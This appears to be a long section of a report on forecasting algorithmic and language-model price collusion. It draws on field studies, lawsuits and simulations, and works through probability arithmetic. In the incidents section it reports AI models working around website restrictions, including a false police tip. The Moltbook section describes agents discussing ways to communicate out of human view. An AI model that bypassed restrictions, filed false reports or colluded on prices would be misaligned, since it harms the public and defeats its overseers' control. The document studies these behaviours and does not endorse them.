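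The baseline market from the simulations shows how this could work. Suppose one seller sets its price for the week and the other's software immediately responds with whatever price earns it the most. The slow seller knows that undercutting will only bring a lower price in response, so its most profitable price is about 1.64, and the fast seller then charges about 1.54. Both prices are above the Nash price of 1.4729. The slow seller earns 6% more than at the Nash price, the fast one earns 32% more, and the average profit gain Δ is about 0.38. Frick's soft actor-critic sellers reached a smaller gain in 50,000 periods of learning. Here, neither seller has to punish the other or care about future profit.

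The slow seller has to understand how its rival will react, and German stations without software apparently did not raise their prices when a neighbour adopted it. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a fast seller that commits to its algorithm for several periods can bring about supracompetitive prices by itself, even against a rival that understands less, considers only current profit and so could not sustain collusion. In the paper's simulations, prices quickly reached this outcome when the rival used a learning rule. The result comes from theory and simulation and still needs to be tested in a real market. If it holds there, slow learning protects customers less than it seemed to in the market where both sellers ran the same program at the same speed.

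### Evidence from Bol.com

Prices on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, both rose and fell. *Algorithms in the Marketplace* (Wieting and Sapi, 2021) tracked the price of the most prominently displayed offer for about 2,800 popular products over more than two months.

Prices were particularly high when two algorithms competed in a market with a medium number of sellers. Algorithmic sellers lowered the price when they had enough competitors, and also when they had none. Wieting and Sapi suggest that a manager with many products cannot adjust each price by hand, and that software corrects the resulting mistakes.

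The fall in prices with many sellers matches the simulations, in which collusion weakened as more sellers joined. The lower monopoly prices could not have appeared in those simulations because they included no overstretched manager for the software to replace. A retailer with thousands of neglected products might charge some customers less after adopting pricing software.

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, study sellers that compete for advertising space as well as on price. Their Amazon data are consistent with lower prices where many sellers use algorithms and searching takes customers a lot of effort. If algorithms learn to bid less for advertising, sellers' costs fall, and they may pass some of the savings on to customers through lower prices. A simulation that models pricing without advertising leaves out this effect.

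### RealPage and other shared suppliers

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov report that by mid-2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 US lawsuits claiming that landlords had used the software to coordinate on higher rents. A similar suit concerned hotels in Las Vegas. The plaintiffs describe a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors deal with one supplier instead of with each other.

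The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 over its use of landlords' private data. In October 2025, a group of landlords, including the large property manager Greystar, agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' claims. The next month, the department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. It would bar the software from using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and let RealPage train its models only on private data at least twelve months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company did not admit wrongdoing, and a settlement does not establish how much rents rose.

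Landlords supply data that competitors would normally keep to themselves, and the software uses it in its advice. The alleged harm can therefore occur without trial and error or retaliation. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites evidence from Calder-Wang and Kim that a common rental-pricing algorithm takes competitors' profits into account, and so behaves partly as if the landlords were one firm. Eschenbaum and colleagues' separated sellers failed to collude even with the same algorithm, but nobody was pooling their data.

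*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, from July 2026, is a field study of electricity markets in which battery owners delegate their bids to specialist providers. Bids from the same provider moved together more than bids from different ones, and the difference grew after a July 2025 reform improved the information available about the state of the market. Where fewer providers controlled more of the capacity, local bids moved together more closely and average bids varied more within the day.

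Programs can move their bids together without bidding too high. Two programs that read the same forecast will both raise their bids before a shortage, as they would in a competitive market. After the reform, bids became higher in periods of scarcity but lower in periods of abundance. The study's main lesson for other markets is that many apparently separate firms may react to news in unison when they rely on the same provider. This could also happen if many retailers ask one language model for prices.

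### High prices without self-taught collusion

The field studies have confirmed that prices can rise when competing sellers automate their pricing. Automation does not always raise prices, however. Market prices fell at first on Amazon and in some markets on Bol.com. The studies have not tested whether real programs learn on their own to punish price cuts, because none could inspect a learning program's strategy.

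| Possible cause of higher prices | Must the software learn? | What a forecaster should ask the retailers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment (possible in German petrol) | Yes | Will both run learning software for a year or more? |
| Resetting rules (Amazon) | No | Does the software offer such a rule, and are there fewer than six serious competitors? |
| Unequal repricing speed (online retail) | No | Will one retailer reprice much faster, and will the other notice? |
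| Pooled data (alleged of RealPage) | No | Will both send private data to the same supplier? |

Three of the four causes need no learning, so a forecaster who relied on the Q-learning simulations could be right about higher prices but wrong about why. The cause still matters for forecasting how much prices will rise and when. A resetting rule can work within days, while the German margins took about a year to rise. Evidence against Q-learning, such as its long training time, has little bearing on the other three causes, so a forecaster who dismisses the simulations should still assign some probability to higher prices.

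### Moltbook

There is much less field evidence on language models. The largest public gathering of agents so far has been Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026. Only AI agents were supposed to post, but people could read the posts. Agents wrote about whether they were conscious, invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and discussed ways to talk without human readers. Some observers took this as a sign of an independent machine society.

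People had a large part in what happened on Moltbook. Every agent had an owner, who wrote its instructions and could tell it what to post. The security company Wiz, in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), found that the site's database listed about 1.5 million agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site did not check whether an account belonged to an AI, so a person could pose as one.

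*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate which agents were acting independently. The software behind many of the agents woke them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posted at a steady rhythm, which a human prompt broke. None of the viral episodes that Li traced started with a clearly autonomous agent. The method can err in both directions, since a person can schedule posts and an agent can react irregularly to events, but timing is better evidence than the text of the posts, which a human could have dictated.

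Unlike the simulated societies, Moltbook had real owners, a real audience and varied instructions that no laboratory had written. But it lacked the control that makes a simulation informative. Readers usually did not know an agent's model or prompt, whereas Emergence AI knew both for the agents in its five worlds. The site also rewarded attention, which gave owners a reason to make their agents say startling things.

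Moltbook therefore can't confirm or refute a forecast that agents left to themselves will form hostile groups or conspire. It does show that agents in public use may have owners who want them to misbehave. The simulations described earlier had no such owners, because the researchers wrote all the instructions.

### Incidents on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

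Unlike sandbox experiments, reports of this kind show that the behaviour can get past the safeguards actually in place, and they show how it affects people. The police site marked the false tip as spam, so the harm was small. But nobody detected and reported the incident for two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. A sandbox that records every action would not have revealed that delay.

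Calculating a rate from the incidents requires a count of total use. Ten unintended actions would be a rate of one in 1,000 if a company's agents had carried out 10,000 tasks with live web access, but one in a million if they had carried out ten million. For workarounds, the count should include only the times an agent met a restriction and could have got past it, because tasks without an obstacle don't show how the agent handles one.

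The number of incidents is uncertain too. Investigators may never find an action that looks like ordinary web traffic, and a rise in reports from one year to the next could reflect worse behaviour, more use or a more careful search. These cases also come from Anthropic's own evaluations and internal work, where tasks and permissions may differ from those of customers, so a rate calculated from them would need adjusting before anyone applied it to a shop's pricing agent.

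### Missing data on trade between agents

No field study discussed here covers a market where language models set the prices. The German data end in 2018, before language models could have done this, and the battery study covers specialist bidding software. Anthropic's Project Deal involved real goods, but it was an experiment among employees of one company.

To judge whether the language-model results apply to deployed agents, researchers would first need to know how many sales have an AI agent on both sides. They would also need to know which model each agent ran, what its owner told it to do, and how often a person changed or cancelled its decisions. Prices alone would not be enough, because a high price might come from the model, the owner's instructions or a rise in costs.

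Online marketplaces could help researchers avoid the guesswork in the German study by recording when an agent places or accepts an offer, and by introducing agent pricing earlier for some randomly chosen products than for others. Researchers could then compare prices without an instrumental variable, and compare any reports of collusion with the total number of trades.

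## Turning simulation results into probabilities

Without field studies of language-model pricing, a forecaster has to rely mostly on simulation results. Turning them into a probability takes a little arithmetic and several judgements, and the judgements affect the answer far more.

### Fixing the forecast

The forecast "AI sellers will collude" is too vague to assign a probability. A usable forecast specifies the agents, setting, outcome, deadline and comparison. One example is that, by the end of 2027, language models will set the competing prices in a randomly chosen product market with two to four online sellers, and customers will therefore pay at least 5% more over three months than if people had kept setting the prices.

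Small changes to this wording can greatly change the probability. If the forecast compared prices with the Nash price, it could come true even if the software had no effect, because people in Werner's experiment also priced above that level. Nobody can observe what people would have charged, so the forecast also needs a substitute, such as the prices of similar products whose sellers did not adopt the software.

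### Four factors

The probability then splits into four parts. The values here are invented to illustrate the method.

| Factor | Question | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Will language models set the competing prices by the deadline? | 0.4 |
| Matching conditions | If so, will the market resemble the sandbox in the ways known to matter, such as visible rival prices and no manager who overrides them? | 0.3 |
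| Effect in simulation | In what share of sandbox runs under those conditions did prices rise as much as the forecast requires? | 0.7 |
| Transfer | If the effect occurs in the sandbox, will it also occur with real customers, costs and rivals? | 0.25 |

0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.021

The forecast is about 2% per market. Using the simulation's 0.7 directly would give a probability 33 times as high.

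Each factor assumes that the ones above it hold, so the 0.3 is a share of the markets that adopt, not of all markets. The two shares can differ a lot. German petrol stations that adopted pricing software already faced more competitors than other stations, so a forecaster who used the share of all markets that have few sellers would have overestimated how many adopting markets matched the simulation.

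Simulation results are also less likely to match deployment when a person approves an agent's price changes, because the sellers in most sandboxes set prices without human approval. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, describe blueprints that AI vendors offer to merchants. The agents connect to the merchant's catalogue, stock and pricing systems, and can prepare price changes for a person to approve.

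Suppose the 0.7 came from 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which puts the forecast between 1.4% and 2.6%. Transfer is much less certain. If it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.6, the forecast ranges from 0.4% to 5%. Researchers would therefore improve this forecast more by testing transfer than by running the same market another hundred times.

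Ideally, we would base the transfer factor on a track record of sandbox effects that someone later checked in real use, but few such checks exist. *Measurement Without Validity* (Seshadri et al., 2026) reports one, which compared real people with language models playing customers in retail support tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so no single discount would correct both errors. In a market, the errors could also grow because each seller reacts to the others.

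The two retailers in the earlier example have already decided to hand over their pricing to software, so for them adoption is close to 1. If that software is a language model and the other values stay the same, the forecast is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.25, or about 5%. That covers only the effect seen in the simulation. A complete forecast would add the chance that resetting rules or pooled data also raise their prices.

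### Updating on field evidence

Suppose a field study finds higher prices in markets where language models compete. The forecaster has to estimate how likely that finding would be if the effect seen in simulation did not transfer to real markets, since sellers who buy new software might be planning to raise prices anyway. If the finding had a 60% chance with transfer and a 20% chance without it, it would be three times as likely with transfer.

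By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds of transfer by three, which raises its probability from 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3) to 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1). The whole forecast doubles to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.042.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence several times. The German petrol study has appeared in at least three versions, all about the same stations. A forecaster who treated these as separate findings, each three times as likely if the results transfer, would multiply the odds by 27 and put the probability of transfer at 0.9. Evidence about a different kind of software, such as the German stations' programs, should also count for less.

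### A thousand markets

Even at a probability of about 2% per market, we would expect 21 cases in 1,000 markets, or 42 after the update. The cases could occur separately or all at once, depending on what the markets have in common.

If every market used different software and transfer in each were independent of transfer in the others, there would very likely be between 12 and 30 cases. At the other extreme, if every seller used the same model, there would be about 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 84 cases if that model behaved in shops as it did in the sandbox, and none if it did not.

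| | Unrelated software | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cases | 21 | 21 |
| Probability of no cases | Practically zero | 75% |
| Probability of 50 or more cases | Practically zero | 25% |

Real markets lie between these extremes and may be moving towards the right-hand column. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) notes that internet platforms increasingly distribute their own pricing algorithms to sellers. One update to such an algorithm could change prices in hundreds of markets on the same day.

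A small sample is more informative when the markets share one model. If a regulator reliably checked 100 such markets and found no cases, it could practically rule out transfer for that model, because transfer would have produced about eight. If the markets used unrelated software, there would be a 12% chance of finding no cases even if the forecast was right.

### Judging the sandbox evidence

One striking run shows only that an outcome is possible, because the next run may end differently. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulated two sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales and ignore each other's prices. Under their demand formula, the competitive price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. Of three runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one ended near the collusive price, and one settled at neither.

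Forecasters should also discount simulation results for selective reporting, because researchers are more likely to publish surprising results. If 20 teams each test a setting with no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a false positive. Selection also matters when researchers report it openly. Luo and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano as sellers, then concentrated on GPT-5-mini because GPT-5-nano mostly went straight to the competitive price. A forecaster who does not know which model real shops will buy should count the results for both.

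Every result should include the model version, because firms withdraw old models and new ones may behave differently. Luo and colleagues could not repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment because the original models were no longer available. With a similar prompt and no earlier history, GPT-5-mini charged the competitive price unless it started from high prices. The change of model may not fully explain why prices were lower than in the original experiment, because the GPT-5-mini sellers could choose from only four prices. Fish and colleagues' own rerun with GPT-5.2 still produced high prices.

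A robustness test is most useful when it changes the assumption most likely to fail in real use. For language models, that is probably how the owner sets them up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues tested this in a market for identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two language-model sellers kept prices high when each saw the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and named a new price every period. Prices fell to nearly the competitive level when each seller instead saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 periods, set the probabilities with which software chose each price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the rival's price or summarising the history lowered prices most, while switching from single prices to probabilities made little difference.

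Prompts can matter just as much. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 57% above the competitive benchmark for two GPT-5-mini sellers and 22% above it for DeepSeek-R1. Instructing the GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion lowered their price to 29% below the benchmark. But in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a prohibition in the prompt had no effect. A forecaster who knows the model but not its instructions therefore knows rather little about how it will behave.

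Simulations should include rivals that run different software, because deployed competitors often will. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) points out that most studies of how groups of agents behave run every agent on the same base model. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' simulated market, a language model kept prices high when paired with a copy of itself but did badly against a fast-learning algorithm called coin betting. Coin betting stayed one or two price steps below the language model and took 71% of the industry's profit. The language model gave up its high price after about 200 periods.

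Forecasters should give a demonstrated mechanism more weight than a price level, because knowing the mechanism helps them identify which change would end the effect. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) finds that implementation details within a single class of algorithm can determine whether the outcome looks collusive or competitive. Luo and colleagues found that their pretrained pairs made no credible threats, which are punishments a seller would have good reason to carry out. Without such threats, a rival has less reason to keep its own price up, even when profits are high.

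The agents' prices should be compared with prices set by people, which customers would otherwise pay. In Werner's market, three algorithms charged no more than three experienced people did. If the agents are meant to simulate people, the comparison should also cover individual behaviour, as it did in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*.

A null result should count only for conditions like those tested. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that one class of learning algorithms reached competitive prices in the same kind of duopoly where Q-learning and language models had not. It also proves that another class, which performs at least as well in the long run as any single fixed price would have, can reach arbitrarily high prices if customers cannot decline to buy. Null results for ordinary algorithms do not extend to language models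 either. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' market, 20 of 21 pairings of standard algorithms, excluding those with the algorithm UCB, ended at the competitive level, but language models could still keep prices high.

### Five criteria for a practically relevant algorithm

Den Boer and colleagues propose five criteria that a colluding algorithm should meet before anyone treats it as a practical threat:

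1. Demand is random, as it is in real markets.
2. The firms do not know the demand function, and cannot use it to choose the list of allowed prices.
3. Researchers measure the gain by the firm's actual objective, such as total discounted profit, and not by profit after learning has finished.
4. The firms do not have to start their algorithms in a synchronised way, since that would take some coordination.
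5. The algorithm earns high profits with its own kind and also does well against reasonable competitive algorithms.

Den Boer and colleagues consider the last criterion crucial. Two programs that always charge the monopoly price will earn a lot together, but no sensible firm would run one without knowing what its rival uses.

None of the recent experiments with high prices meets all five. The table covers three of them.

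| Criterion | Fish and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demand | Mildly, in one variation | No | No |
| Demand unknown to the firms | Yes | No, the price list comes from the Nash and monopoly prices | Partly, the price range ends at the monopoly price |
| Gain measured by the firm's objective | No, last 50 periods only | Yes, includes the cost of adapting | Yes, in contests with standard algorithms |
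| No synchronised start | No | Partly, sellers train separately | No |
| Good results against competitive rivals | Tested only against the same model | Partly, mostly within one family of algorithms | Mixed, beats slow learners and loses to some fast ones |

Luo and colleagues come closest to addressing the choice of algorithm. They trained 1,000 Q-learning strategies in pairs, then matched strategies from different pairs for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers reprice every 15 minutes. They looked for combinations in which neither owner would gain by switching to another type of strategy or another speed of learning. When sellers had equal costs, one such combination reached about 70% of the extra profit available from collusion, and another reached about 50%. When one seller's cost was 20% lower, collusion no longer persisted, because the lower-cost seller gained too much by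 undercutting.

Carissimo and colleagues argue that collusion requires designers to choose their algorithms' settings jointly, and that algorithms whose settings are best replies to one another set roughly competitive prices. The equal-cost result counts against the strongest form of that argument. But retailers rarely have identical costs, so the unequal-cost case is probably a better guide to their pricing.

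The algorithms that meet more of the criteria are those that researchers built to collude. Meylahn and den Boer (2022), in *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly*, prove that their algorithm, playing against a copy of itself, reaches the prices that maximize joint profit when both firms gain from colluding. Against a certain class of rivals that do not collude, it settles on its most profitable price given theirs. It does not need to know the demand function. Loots and den Boer (2023), in *Data-driven collusion and competition in a pricing duopoly with multinomial logit demand*, prove a similar result for an algorithm that infers its rival's sales from the rival's prices. A doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic collusion in a price oligopoly* (2024), adds algorithms that firms can start at different times, with different settings, and without knowing that a competitor uses the same one.

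These proofs make it hard to argue that the criteria can't be met. The profit criterion remains the weak point, at least for Meylahn and den Boer, whose results concern the prices the algorithm eventually reaches, not how soon a firm would benefit. The proofs mainly affect a forecaster's estimate of adoption, because the relevant probability is that competing firms install software designed to collude, which is much less likely than their installing ordinary pricing software.

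Wu and Zeevi's study provides a null result under conditions close to the criteria. Demand is random and unknown, and sellers that track their competitors' prices compete with sellers that ignore them. Those that track prices earn more, so every seller has a reason to track them, and prices then move to the competitive level. The sellers care only about their next sale and never try to influence a rival's later prices, so the result does not rule out punishment by software that does try to influence them.

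### Transportability

In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim formalize the question of when a result from one population applies to another. They complain that researchers list "threats" to validity but rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying a result elsewhere. They define transportability as a licence to apply a causal effect found in an experiment to a population that researchers can only observe.

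The forecaster draws a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks every point where the sandbox and the real market might differ. The result is called a selection diagram. The forecaster then uses a set of rules called the do-calculus to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the real market.

In the simplest case, only the number of sellers differs. The forecaster reweights the sandbox results by the number of sellers, n, found in real markets:

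P*(high price | do(adopt)) = Σ P(high price | do(adopt), n) × P*(n)

The asterisk marks real markets, and do(adopt) means that someone makes the sellers adopt the software instead of observing those who chose to. Suppose researchers ran equal numbers of sandbox runs with two and four sellers, and prices rose in 80% of the two-seller runs and 20% of the four-seller runs. The sandbox average is 50%. If 30% of real markets have two sellers and 70% have four, the estimate for real markets is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%.

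Reweighting by the number of sellers works only if nothing else that affects prices differs between the simulation and the real market. It cannot correct for shops using prompts that nobody has tested. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give a procedure for deciding whether results can be transferred, given any selection diagram. The procedure assumes the diagram is correct, so a forecaster who leaves a difference out of it will get a definite but wrong answer.

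Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a treatment study's results to patients elsewhere. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for doing so. In the factored forecast, a reweighted figure can replace the raw 0.7, and the transfer factor then has to cover only unmeasured differences.

### Checking several patterns at once

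Ecologists have long had to decide when to trust simulations of many interacting individuals. In pattern-oriented modelling, they compare a simulation with several patterns observed at different scales rather than with a single overall result. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* (Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm, 2012) applies this method to a simulation of field voles. Topping, Odderskær and Kahlert (2013) tested a model of Danish skylarks, intended for land-use policy, against 13 years of data on the birds' distribution and density, breeding success and seasonal changes in territories.

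Matching one observed pattern is weak support for a simulation because different individual behaviour can produce the same overall result, as *Beyond Corroboration* explains. For example, a modeller could adjust a simulation of German petrol stations until margins rose by 38%. The simulation would be more convincing if the same settings also produced no rise where only one station adopted, a delay of about a year before margins rose, and quick responses to price cuts but not to price rises. A fixed rule of matching every price cut would reproduce the quick responses but probably not the delay.

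Before comparing a simulation with the world, researchers can check that it responds sensibly to inputs whose effect they already know. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, Degli Esposti (2026) had 120 simulated residents of an invented town react to notices about their water supply that ranged from very positive to very negative. Degli Esposti registered seven pass-or-fail criteria in advance. The residents reacted badly to a notice meant to be mildly positive, which Degli Esposti traced to its mention of unresolved problems. After Degli Esposti rewrote the notice, the reactions followed the expected order and the simulation met all seven criteria. The evidence would be stronger if the simulation had passed with the original notices, because rewriting a notice after a failure could hide a fault in the simulated residents.

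### Predictions registered before deployment

A forecaster can do the same for a real market by publishing the prediction before the software goes live, along with the model version, the price threshold and a date for checking the result. This prevents anyone from moving the threshold afterwards and puts failed predictions on record alongside successful ones. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) describes controlled and live evaluations as complementary evidence. A registered prediction connects the two because forecasters can test the same claim in both.

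Over time, researchers could replace guesses about transfer with a record of how often sandbox effects later appear in deployment. If they registered 40 effects and 10 later appeared, 0.25 would be a reasonable starting probability for the next one. Forecasts of a few per cent are harder to check. In 100 markets, a forecast of 2.1% implies about two cases and a forecast of 4.2% about four, but chance could easily produce either number under either forecast. A thousand markets would usually be enough to tell which forecast was closer, unless the sellers all depend on the same model.

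### Whether to act on weak evidence

Calvano and colleagues thought their simulations should alarm competition authorities, and acting early can be justified even at a low probability. Watching a market costs little, and the harm may be hard to undo because customers seldom get back what they overpaid. Proof may also come late, since German margins took about a year to rise. At a probability of 2.1%, a check that costs €1,000 per market is worth making if it would prevent more than about €48,000 of harm in an affected market.

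By the same calculation, an investigation that costs €100,000 would have to prevent almost €5 million in harm. False alarms would also outnumber real cases. Suppose a screening test catches 90% of affected markets and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 markets, 21 of them affected, it would flag 19 affected markets and 98 unaffected ones, so investigators would spend most of their time on unaffected markets.

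Den Boer and colleagues conclude in the published version of their paper that agencies have no reason yet to be "overly suspicious of pricing algorithms", except where firms use software to run a cartel or write it with collusive intent. They report that some other critics call the attention to self-taught collusion a waste of enforcement resources. A decade of research on Q-learning would also be misdirected if resetting rules and pooled data turn out to cause most of the harm. Carissimo and colleagues add that even banning pricing algorithms might not help consumers much.

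A probability of a few per cent justifies cheap measures that also improve the next forecast, such as requiring marketplaces to record which offers an AI agent made, but not treating a firm as a suspect because it bought pricing software.

### How authorities and developers have used simulations

Competition authorities seem to have used the simulations mainly to decide what to investigate. Den Boer and colleagues write that algorithmic collusion has shifted antitrust priorities and large enforcement budgets. But the US case against RealPage concerned landlords' private data, and much of the proposed US legislation also concerns private data. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a 2024 Senate bill, targets algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data.

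The simulations could also help authorities decide what to inspect. Den Boer and colleagues recommend that authorities learn to recognise code that contains a colluding part, a competing part and a switch between them. That would not work for a language model, which has no such visible parts. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may need to examine the model's instructions and written reasoning. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' results imply that an audit must also cover which prices the model sees and how often it sets its own, since the same kind of model priced high or competitively depending on those choices.

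AI developers use sandboxes to compare model versions and find failures before customers do, as Anthropic did with its three agents on a shared machine. Test results can also affect whether a model is released. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading developers have tied deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds, and that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

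Sandboxes are well suited to testing whether agents have crossed a capability threshold, because a single example can show that they have. To forecast how often deployed agents will collude or sabotage each other, a developer must also estimate how widely the agents will be adopted, how often deployment conditions will match those in the sandbox, and how well the simulated behavior will transfer. Dave and colleagues, who used language models to simulate AI companies, funders and a regulator, call their simulation "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor" and leave the patterns it produces to be tested empirically.
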